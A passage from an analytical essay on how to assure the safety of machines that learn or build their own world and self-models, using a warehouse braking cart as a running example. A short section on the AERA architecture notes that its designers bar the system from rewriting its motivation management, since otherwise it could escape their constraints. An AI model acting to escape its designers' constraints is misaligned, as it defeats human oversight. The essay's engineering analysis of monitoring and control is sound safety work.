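Certifiers are mainly concerned with when a model changes. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on data collected in service, but each new version must go through safety assurance before release. For learning AI, the agency accepts that "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The agency suggests that this may require new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

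Taken literally, this distinction puts a cart that re-estimates one number after every reading in the harder category, and a 4,000-line program written by a language model in the easier one, provided that people assured the program and froze it before use. The distinction makes sense for inspection, since an inspector can examine the finished program but not the cart's future estimates. But it is a poor guide to how much a change can alter the machine's behaviour. An estimator that can only move b between 3 and 4 m/s² may need much less scrutiny than a complete new program.

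The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation regulator, similarly covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes those that learn in operation. As of late 2026, aviation's standard for frozen models is still a draft. The FAA gave learning AI a lower priority and expected work on its assurance to stay at an early research stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

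The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance allows for automatic updates and for updates that differ from place to place.

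For the cart, such a plan might let b vary between 3 and 4 m/s², require a minimum number of readings before any increase, and specify the tests that every new value must pass. A change outside those limits would need a new review. The approach works best when the manufacturer can predict what kind of change will be needed, which is easier for a single braking figure than for a program the machine has not yet written.

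Freezing every model also has a drawback. The National Academies committee notes that machines on open roads, for example, will meet new kinds of vehicle even within their approved operating domain. It concludes that such systems need a continuous cycle of detecting novelty, collecting data for training and verification, retraining, and adjusting the controller. The cycle can produce a series of frozen versions that people check one by one, but until the next version arrives, every vehicle in the fleet uses a model that lacks the new object.

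## The argument from complexity

A fleet that has never recorded a new kind of vehicle has one gap among many. Advocates of learned and self-built models start from such gaps and argue roughly as follows:

1. An open environment, such as a public road, has too many relevant states for anyone to list.
2. A model that people write by hand therefore leaves some of them out.
3. A machine can fail when it meets a state that its model leaves out.
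4. A system that learns can cover states that its designers missed.

According to the argument from complexity, a machine in an open environment should rely on a model that it learned or built itself. This doesn't quite follow, because a learned model also makes mistakes that a hand-built one would not. The conclusion requires evidence that learning prevents more harm than it causes.

### Faults in rare combinations

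Thórisson's version concerns faults inside the software. In MIRI's *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he argues that large hand-written systems are bound to contain mistakes, and that many of these appear only under particular combinations of the system's internal state and its surroundings. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions describe the cart's warehouse, and its software has 1,000 internal states. There are then about a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 33 years. The Ariane 501 software had a fault of this kind, which was harmless until the rocket's horizontal speed passed a certain value.

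Thórisson concludes that only exposure to every possible environmental state could make such a system reliable, and that this is impossible for a complex system. But a proof can cover states without listing them. The cart's invariant holds for infinitely many speeds and distances, and the fuzz-test proofs of 2026 cover every input under 64 MB. Thórisson adds that most of the hidden faults are coding slips rather than errors of meaning, and proof now handles coding slips best. Learned models can also have faults hidden in rare combinations, as the Manhattan network did.

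His second complaint, that hand-written systems cannot inspect themselves, belongs to the argument from self-modelling.

David Atkinson, a researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepts premise 1 but draws a different conclusion from it. In MIRI's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, he holds that the nearly infinite number of states limits both testing and formal methods. He proposes studying how people decide to trust a machine in operation, and designing machines that give them good evidence for that decision. So the size of the state space does not by itself favour learning.

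### Proofs about foreseen environments

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, criticizes the environment model rather than the code. He argues that designers cannot describe an environment in all its complexity or foresee which environments a machine will enter (reported in Davey (2016), *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*). If the machine meets something unforeseen, a proof about the foreseen environment may no longer apply. The objection is sound, and the wet floor illustrates it.

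Steunebrink's alternative is a system that starts from a small amount of code and changes itself in small, reversible steps. It tests each change against experience, phases in the ones that work and drops the others. Teachers supervise its growth in controlled settings, where mistakes do little harm.

However, the method has a weakness similar to that of the proofs. If the cart tries a later braking point and makes 1,000 good stops on dry floors, its experience supports the change, but it will still crash on a wet floor. Reversing the software change would not undo the collision. A teacher who thinks of wetting the floor could prevent the crash, but so could an engineer who thinks of adding wetness to the equations.

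### Eight disturbances and two responses

Supporters of the complexity argument often cite the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, a regulator selects a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

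The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. Take eight disturbances and two responses:

- Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most twice in the whole table.
- The regulator therefore gets the same outcome for at most two of the eight disturbances.
- Eight disturbances then lead to at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes.

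Some tables allow exactly four outcomes. In one, response A turns disturbance i into outcome i, and response B turns it into outcome i − 1, or 8 when i is 1. Using A for odd disturbances and B for even ones gives the outcomes 1, 3, 5 and 7. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. The eight disturbances have a variety of 3 bits and the two responses have a variety of 1 bit, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

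Suppose the disturbances are eight floors with different friction, the responses are two braking points, and the outcome is the exact place where the cart stops. The cart will then stop in at least four different places. But safety depends only on whether the cart stops before the obstacle. If it always brakes early enough for the most slippery floor, that one response gives the outcome "stopped in time" on all eight. The same outcome then appears eight times in one column, so the law's assumption fails.

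Ashby covers this case with a second formula. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc), here 8/(8 × 1) = 1. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls such a reduction buffering. A wide safety margin is a form of buffering and can replace a large repertoire of responses.

Even when the machine needs many responses, the law does not favour learning. A hand-written formula that computes a braking point from measured friction can give a different response for each sensor reading. Ashby also showed that the information a regulator receives limits how much variety it can remove. If the cart's camera produces the same image for a wet floor and a dry one, neither a programmer nor a training algorithm can make the cart use that image to tell them apart.

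### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) gave their paper a title that sounds like direct support for the argument, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator is one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator picks its response by a fixed function h from the state of the system to a response.

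To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest, which leaves one response per state.

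Conant and Ashby call the function h a model because the regulator's actions mirror the system's states, but h predicts nothing. "Brake when the obstacle is 25 m away" is such a function, and by the usual definition it is a controller. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h could even assign the same action to every state. Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety, since the outcomes have zero entropy if a cart hits the obstacle at the same speed every time.

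The theorem also doesn't specify where h comes from. Conant and Ashby write that people may build the model explicitly, or that it may develop as they improve the regulator. They come closest to the complexity argument when they note that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the best function changes with them. The function then needs updating, which either an engineer with new friction measurements or a learning algorithm can do.

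### World models inside general agents

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about models that do predict. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can observe how the agent acts on different goals can compute an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

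√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose P is the chance that the cart skids when it brakes in a certain spot. The goal is to brake there 100 times, and the cart must commit with its first action to either "at most k skids" or "more than k skids". If P is 0.3, an ideal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. An observer can infer from this switch that P is about 0.3 without looking inside the agent.

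With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound for P = 0.3 is about 0.07. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. For the random agents, δ must be below one half.

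These results weaken the idea that a versatile machine can do without a world model. They do not show that the model must be learned, although Richens and colleagues describe their agents as having learned it. An engineer could write down every P by hand and add a planner that uses them, and the agent would satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also does not apply to every machine. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal without containing any information about P. A cart that only has to brake at a set distance doesn't need to handle a wide range of multi-step goals either, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a model.

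The error bound is also loose for rare events. For P = 0.001, with the same δ and n, it is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. For an event with a one-in-a-billion chance, the bound drops below the probability only when the agent can handle goals with more than two billion sub-goals. A very capable agent can therefore still be badly wrong about the events that matter most in safety engineering.

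Richens and colleagues conclude, against premise 4, that training an agent to handle varied tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. If an environment is too complex for anyone to model, a trained agent is not guaranteed to cope with long tasks there.

### Restricting the operating domain

The most practical reply to premise 1 is to make the environment less open. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, and they give examples from aircraft and self-driving cars. A warehouse operator can fence off the cart's aisles, keep people out and stop the cart when the floor is wet.

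This works to the extent that the operator can enforce the restriction. If the floor is wet one day in ten, the cart stands idle on those days, and someone has to notice when the roof leaks. Nobody can fence off a public road, so Steunebrink's objection still mostly applies there. Designers can also overlook cases within a restricted domain. Airports are among the most closely controlled outdoor places, but the A320's designers still used a definition of landing that didn't cover the Warsaw touchdown.

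### Covering people with a set of behaviours

Premise 2 is that a hand-built model leaves out some states because nobody can list them all. But a model that uses sets can cover states without listing them, since one inequality can cover infinitely many. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using sets to model people because they doubt anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

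At 20 m/s on a dry floor, the cart needs 2.5 s to stop. If a person can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, the cart must have 5 m clear on each side of its path when it starts braking. The model doesn't need to represent the person's psychology, and the proof holds whether the person is careful or distracted.

But a person running at 8 m/s covers 20 m in the same 2.5 s, and no warehouse aisle has that much room. The cart could slow to 2 m/s, a tenth of its original speed, which would reduce the stopping time to 0.25 s and the clearance to 2 m. A cyclist doing 10 m/s would still be outside the set. Sets handle uncertainty only about quantities that the modeller has named, so they do not help with a box falling from a shelf if the model does not include falling boxes. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than it looks but still partly true.

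### Carrying model error into the guarantee

Many omissions do no harm, which limits premise 3. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The cart's model, for example, can ignore the colour of the walls. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its simulator represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The simplification had no certified error bound, but the robot would only lose a point if it misjudged the rubber.

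For omissions that do matter, Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the model's own error in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε. The probability that the real system stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000, this is about 0.90. The estimate is conservative, because a wrong prediction does not always cause an accident.

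The formula also implies that guarantees over long periods require a very small ε. If the cart makes ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guarantee falls below 3%. To guarantee a failure chance of no more than one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step.

Somebody also has to estimate ε. By a standard statistical rule, N independent trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/N. Supporting ε = 10⁻⁴ would therefore require about 30,000 error-free trials, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. If every trial took place on a dry floor, the estimate would not apply to wet floors, where the model is wrong at every step. The calculation works for errors whose frequency people can measure, but premise 3 is mostly about omissions that nobody has noticed.

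*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. The monitor can catch an omission that nobody foresaw, but it must do so while the cart still has room to stop.

### Dickson and Omohundro

Dickson (2024) argued in an online essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that explicit models can cover very little of the physical world, and that people should not expect strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Dickson criticised Dalrymple and colleagues, as well as an earlier paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

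One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

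Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

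Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's points but not with the conclusion. He replied that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify whatever system already exists. He argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has models tested against experiments. He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and the software proofs of 2026 have largely confirmed this. His main concern was infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer chips, which he thought would need proofs to withstand attacks by powerful AI systems.

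Others in the discussion objected that knowing the basic laws is not enough. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and often choose them based on measurements. One participant doubted that anyone could use quantum theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

Rowhammer, a hardware attack that Omohundro uses as an example, illustrates the difficulty. Computer memory stores bits in cells, and repeatedly accessing some cells can flip bits in their neighbours. A proof about the digital design would not cover this if its model treated the cells as independent. Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical effect and then rewriting programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns. That may well work, but people first had to discover the omission, even in a device whose every cell engineers had designed.

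The two sides often have different claims in mind. A comment on Dickson's essay points out that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower goal than predicting what any sequence will do to a body. A machine that blocks every sequence on a list needs no model of the body, and proving that it blocks them is realistic. But it would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

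*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also rejects a choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish, for example, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Such a proof doesn't need complete starting data either, because a model can use an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, instead of its exact value. This answers the demand for perfect data well, but someone still has to show that the temperature stays below the limit, and for a virus in a human body there is often no known limit of that kind.

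### Every method assumes something

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the argument as a whole. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that an explicit world model lets people see those beliefs. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a machine meets some requirement, they add, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

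This puts the two kinds of model on an equal footing, but it does not show that the explicit one is more accurate. Stating an assumption such as "dry floor" beside the equations helps only if someone reads it and checks the floor. A learned model may also rest on weaker assumptions, since it can pick up a regularity that no engineer would think to write down.

They add that the AI systems people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only in a world that can be modelled accurately. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support, and it raises the possibility of recovering such a model from the AI system and auditing it. But the cart can kill someone without planning anything complicated, so the argument does not cover simple machines in complicated places.

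Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the complexity argument. They concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, economies or ecosystems entirely by hand, and suggest having machines learn or write these models instead. They still want people to be able to inspect these models, or at least test them.

That leaves premise 4. Learning clearly covers things that designers cannot write down, such as what a pallet looks like from every angle. Whether it covers a hazard they failed to think of depends on how often the hazard occurs. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and each drives 10 hours a day, for a daily total of 10,000 hours. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 vehicle-hours on average, the fleet meets it about once a day and soon has plenty of examples. If it occurs once in a billion vehicle-hours, the first example will take about 274 years on average.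 Even with the common hazard, the first vehicle to meet it has no examples to learn from.

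## The argument from self-modelling

Advocates of self-built models have a second argument, based on changes in the machine rather than its surroundings. Suppose the cart's brake pads wear down over a year until full braking on a dry floor gives 6 m/s² instead of 8. From 20 m/s the cart now needs 33 m to stop. If its software still uses the old figure of 25 m and starts braking at that distance from the obstacle, the cart hits it at 10 m/s, even though the floor is exactly as the engineers described it.

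The argument runs as follows:

1. What an action does depends partly on the machine's own condition.
2. That condition changes through damage, wear and learning.
3. A description that designers wrote beforehand therefore goes out of date.
4. A machine that acts on an out-of-date description of itself can cause harm.
5. A safe machine must therefore model itself.

The conclusion could mean either that the machine needs a self-model that stays current or that it has to build that model itself. The premises support only the first reading, since a mechanic who measures the brakes every month can also keep the model current. Even the first reading has exceptions. If mechanics always replace the pads before b falls below 6, a cart that assumes a constant 6 is safe on dry floors without tracking wear, though it starts braking 8 m earlier than a cart with new pads needs to.

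A fixed bound like this covers only the changes people expect, not a failure such as a burst brake line. It also works badly for a machine that learns, because each change to the controller can alter the behaviour the description was meant to capture, and monthly inspections are too infrequent to keep track.

### Thórisson's second kind of unpredictability

Thórisson (2012) goes further in *A New Constructivist AI*, blaming manual construction for AI systems that work only in limited domains and break easily. In the interview with MIRI, he says conventional software is unpredictable because of hidden coding faults and also because it runs "blind". Its programmers knew what each step was for, but the software has no representation of how its steps serve its goals.

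Thórisson argues that a system cannot look for better ways to reach its goals unless it can analyse how it reaches them, so it needs a self-model to keep improving. He adds that self-inspection makes a system more predictable.

The claim about improvement is too strong. The model-free method PPO learned to win at Pong without any description of how it plays. Thórisson could reply that people wrote PPO's learning rule and that PPO cannot improve that rule. That reply would narrow the claim to systems that improve how they learn. Such a system might still improve without a self-model by making random changes and testing them, but this would produce many failures, which are unacceptable in a machine near people. So a self-model is a plausible requirement for safe self-improvement, though not for improvement in general.

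### Robots that work out their own shape

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that inferred the layout of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, and its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together. The process was a cycle:

1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
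2. The software searches for body models that would have tilted in the same way, and keeps 15 candidates.
3. It simulates possible movements on all 15 and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software returns to step 2 with the new reading.

After 16 movements, the software used the best model to design a way of moving forward. According to Scientific American, the robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. By repeating the same cycle, the software detected that the leg was shorter, and the robot hobbled on with a new gait.

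The team ran the process 30 times and compared it with two versions that chose movements at random. Each version used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. Choosing the movements that best separated the candidates produced the correct layout more often.

Step 3 is efficient, but it would worry a safety engineer because the most informative movement is the one whose result the software can least predict. A cart following the same rule would test its brakes wherever its candidate models' predictions of the stopping distance differed most, so its operators would have to confine these tests to an empty aisle.

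The robot also had no direct way to check whether its model was right. Disagreement among the 15 candidates was some guide to their actual error, but the rank correlation was only 0.425. People had also narrowed the search considerably. The software considered only flat arrangements of eight limbs, and after the damage it could change the limbs' sizes but not how they were joined, so it could represent a shortened leg but not a seized motor.

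Later robots learned their shape from video. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used a single ordinary camera and arms with four joints. The camera took 12,000 small images while an arm moved through its range. A neural network learned from these images to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. A planner used the network to steer the arm around obstacles whose positions the researchers supplied. When the team replaced one link with a bent one, the images stopped matching the network's predictions, which exposed the damage. Retraining on new images reduced the mismatch.

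A machine that checks its body by camera depends on the quality of the images. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, image noise and cluttered backgrounds significantly degraded existing camera-based methods, although cleaning up the images first restored most of the performance.

A good match between predicted and real images doesn't prove that the model has the joints in the right places. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) therefore combined images with separate measurements of the arm's tip position, and expressed the result as explicit joint axes that an engineer can read. On a real six-joint arm, the learned model's median error was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model. This is good evidence that a machine can describe its body better than its designers did, and in a form they can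 check, although people chose that form and the arm was undamaged.

### Recovery without a new self-model

A damaged machine can sometimes recover without diagnosing the fault. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes robots that did this in less than two minutes by trial and error. They started with estimates of which movements tend to work, then tried a few until they found one that still worked.

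*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), by Koos and colleagues, takes a middle course. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) explains, their robot keeps its model of the undamaged body and never updates it. The robot learns which of the model's suggested movements still work in reality. Koos and colleagues compare the robot to a patient who can predict that a movement will hurt but needs a doctor to find the cause.

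These robots are counterexamples to the step from premise 3 to the conclusion, because an out-of-date self-model can remain useful if the machine learns where not to trust it. However, *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that methods which skip the self-model often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulated intact one. Self-modelling needs more data but can handle much larger changes. Both approaches also require the machine to move while it is damaged, which is acceptable for a legged robot that may fall over a few times in two minutes, but not for a cart with a burst brake line.

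### AERA, step by step

The most ambitious system built on Thórisson's ideas is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a program that starts from a small "seed" and writes most of its own knowledge. It works roughly like this:

1. People supply the seed, which contains top-level goals called drives, some basic commands and a few starting models.
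2. Each model links two patterns, A and B. When A occurs, the model predicts B. When B is a goal, the model makes A a sub-goal.
3. A monitor checks each prediction at its deadline and updates the model's reliability, the number of correct predictions divided by the total number plus one.
4. When a prediction fails, or a goal comes about unexpectedly, the system searches its recent inputs for something that happened beforehand and builds a new model from it.
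5. The system sidelines models whose reliability drops too low, and deletes them if it drops further.
6. Each time a model runs, the system records the fact as a further input. It can therefore learn when its own models succeed and fail.

Step 6 makes the system self-modelling. Suppose the cart has a model which predicts that full braking reduces its speed by 0.8 m/s every tenth of a second. On the first wet floor, the prediction fails. The system finds in its earlier data that the camera had reported a shiny floor. It then adds a second model, a true and useful one about its own competence, which predicts that the braking model will fail on shiny floors.

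It might equally pick a forklift that had just gone past as the cause, because step 4 relies on the rule of thumb that earlier events cause later ones. Only further wet stops can separate the two explanations. The reliability score also reacts slowly. After 1,000 correct predictions and one failure, it is still 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. Nivel and colleagues therefore added a temporary score that treats the model as if it had a fixed number of past cases, so that a long record doesn't delay the decision to stop relying on it.

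Nivel and colleagues tested AERA on conversation. The system observed two people, represented by avatars in a virtual room, as one interviewed the other. In the first experiment, the interviewer asked for coloured blocks and balls to be moved around a table. After observing for about two and a half minutes and 17 turns, the system could take either role without error. The second experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words and questions about recycling bottles, cans and other objects. They gave the system no grammar for this task. After it had observed for about 20 hours, they again found no mistakes, including in the timing of its speech and gestures.

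This was a remarkable result for 2013, but it is weak evidence for the argument from self-modelling. In the first experiment the system observed two of its developers, and in the second it then talked with one of the people it had observed. Neither experiment tested how it coped with an unfamiliar situation. The demonstration used step 6 in a simple way, for example when the system learned that it had to grab an object before moving it. Nivel and colleagues had also built a more advanced form of self-modelling, in which the system monitors and manages its own reasoning, but the demonstration did not use it.

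That unused part lets the system notice that it is missing deadlines and respond, for instance by considering fewer models or lowering the priority of some drives, so it needs care in a safety-critical machine. If one of the drives were "keep away from people", engineers would have to exempt it from being lowered. Nivel and colleagues bar the system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, since otherwise it could escape its designers' constraints. They also restrict the architecture to missions that do not require strict determinism.

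### Software that runs its own model

Software engineers often add a model of a program after the program is finished, and the model then goes stale. In *System Development at Run Time*, Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman propose that the model should be the program. They call a system self-aware if it can use models of its own behaviour, and self-adaptive if it can use them to change that behaviour. A self-modelling system also produces its behaviour by interpreting those models.

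Their method, called Wrappings, separates each problem from the software that might solve it. To brake, the cart's software would pose the problem "stop before the obstacle". A manager program then finds the routines that might apply, rules out those unsuited to the situation, selects one, sets it up, runs it and assesses the result. The system poses each of these steps as a problem in the same way, so it can replace any part of its own software, including the manager. It can also record everything it does, down to a chosen level of detail, and analyse the records.

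Software that runs by interpreting its own description cannot have an outdated description of itself, which removes one source of error. Its description of the brakes can still be out of date, because worn pads change b without changing the code. Landauer and Bellman's system also relies on people more than "self-modelling" suggests, since its developers supply the information about which routine suits which problem.

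Landauer (2016), in *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time*, argues that a system must eventually change its own representations. The number of descriptions of any given size is limited (only 1,024 are ten binary digits long), so in a sufficiently complex environment, a system with a fixed way of describing things will eventually need expressions too large to use in time. This "Get Stuck" result is a reason to build systems that can revise their own concepts, but only where the environment keeps producing situations that need new descriptions. Landauer treats how much of its model a system should build as an engineering choice, because models take time to develop and run.

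### Self-models that people write

Other designs keep the self-model up to date without requiring the machine to create it. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built robots that contain a simulator of themselves and their surroundings. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible next action and avoids those with bad outcomes. People write the simulator, including its description of the robot's body. Hu and colleagues mention later work by Blum and others that used such simulators for safe navigation in crowds.

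If an obstacle is 30 m ahead of the cart, the simulator might compare full braking with half braking. The simulated cart stops after 25 m under full braking, at 8 m/s², but hits the obstacle under half braking, at 4 m/s², so the real cart brakes fully. If worn pads have reduced its deceleration under full braking to 6 m/s², it still hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. Feeding a measured value of b into the simulator fixes this error without changing the structure that people wrote.

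In 2018, Michael Fisher's group at the University of Liverpool and its collaborators proposed an architecture that checks whether a machine is still in the condition that regulators approved. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes an architecture with a self-model and a safety model. The self-model lists the machine's parts and how each should behave, and health-monitoring software updates it. The safety model contains the limits within which regulators certified the machine. If the self-model specifies that a sensor reports 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, a decision-making program can conclude that the sensor has a fault, although wrong values that arrive on time are harder to detect. The program can then alert the operator, ignore the sensor's data or change the mission.

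Their main example is a drone that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. Its self-model contains the rule

antenna works ⇔ (drone can send and drone can receive).

In the example, when the health monitor detects damage to the drone's antenna, the self-model changes to "antenna does not work". A safety monitor infers that the drone cannot transmit and has therefore broken the requirement. The decision-making program then considers other ways to communicate, or an emergency landing.

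The inference is stronger than the rule allows. If the antenna doesn't work, the drone cannot both send and receive, but it may still be able to do one of them. Fisher and colleagues later mention that reception alone may fail, and the drone would then still meet the requirement. The mistake is on the cautious side, and anyone who reads the rule can find it. A learned self-model could contain the same mistake without a line of text that shows it.

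Fisher and colleagues expect the machine only to detect when it is leaving its approved limits, or about to leave them, and to keep the problem from getting worse. They don't expect it to recertify itself after a change. They plan to write the monitors by hand at first, and to use a model checker to explore what happens when different parts fail at any time. The weakness is that people have to list the parts and the ways they can fail. An unlisted failure may still show up as odd behaviour, such as a sensor slowing down for an unknown reason, but only if somebody has specified normal behaviour.

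These designs show that a machine can have a current self-model without building one from nothing. In practice, all the systems divide the work between people and machine:

| System | What people supplied | What the system worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard's four-legged robot | A range of possible bodies and a simulator | The layout of its limbs, and which leg had become shorter |
| The arms of Hu and colleagues | A network design, a camera and joint sensors | The arm's shape at any joint angles |
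| AERA | Drives, basic commands and starting models | Further models, and when they work |
| Wrappings | Routines, and information about when each applies | Which routine to use in the current situation |
| Winfield's robots | A simulator of the robot and its surroundings | The likely result of each possible action |
| Fisher's architecture | The parts, their expected behaviour and the safety limits | The current condition of each part |

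The case for leaving more of the modelling to the machine is strongest when the possible changes are hard to list, as with damage to a complicated body. A hand-built model needs only one measured number to account for brake pad wear.

### What a system cannot find out about itself

No finite physical system can have a complete model of itself, however that model comes about. Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin prove this in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024). Their theorem concerns measuring processes inside the system, each of which reads a limited number of bits.

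The proof relies on a counting argument. A process that reads m bits needs more than m bits of machinery to interpret them. For a simple kind of decision tree, the requirement grows as m² log₂ m, which is 192 when m is 8. The process therefore cannot read enough bits to describe itself, and the proof rules out help from another process in the same system. As a result, the system cannot determine from its own observations what it would do in response to every input. Nor can a supervising component fully determine what another component does, and adding layers of supervision doesn't change this. Fields and colleagues conclude that self-representation "can at best be heuristic", and that systems cannot in general test their self-models by experiment.

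The theorem concerns complete self-descriptions, and the cart does not need one. It needs a lower limit on b, and it gets evidence about b every time it brakes. The theorem also applies to one system observing another, so it gives no reason to prefer a self-model written by people who only watched the machine. Engineers do better than observers because they start from a design. Even a design is not always enough, since by Rice's theorem no algorithm can work out what every possible program computes. But engineers can choose to write programs they can analyse, as the makers of seL4 did.

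Inspection is difficult in practice because it takes time and can change what is being inspected. Steunebrink discussed this with Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His programming system, Sleight, gives a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. By default, Sleight pauses the process under inspection. It can also let the process continue, but then a program that inspects its own running state changes that state. A saved copy avoids this but is soon out of date. If the cart is moving at 20 m/s, a copy of its state that is a tenth of a second old places the cart 2 m behind its real position.

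### A system that trusts its own proofs

Mathematical proof might seem to get around the limits of observation. Steunebrink was working on an implementation of the Gödel machine, a program with one part that performs tasks and another that searches for improvements to any part of the program, including itself. At first, the searching part may make a change only after proving that the change is beneficial in the long run. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, citing 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

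Let T be the formal theory in which the machine writes its proofs, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. If T could prove that all its proofs are correct, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By the theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are correct.

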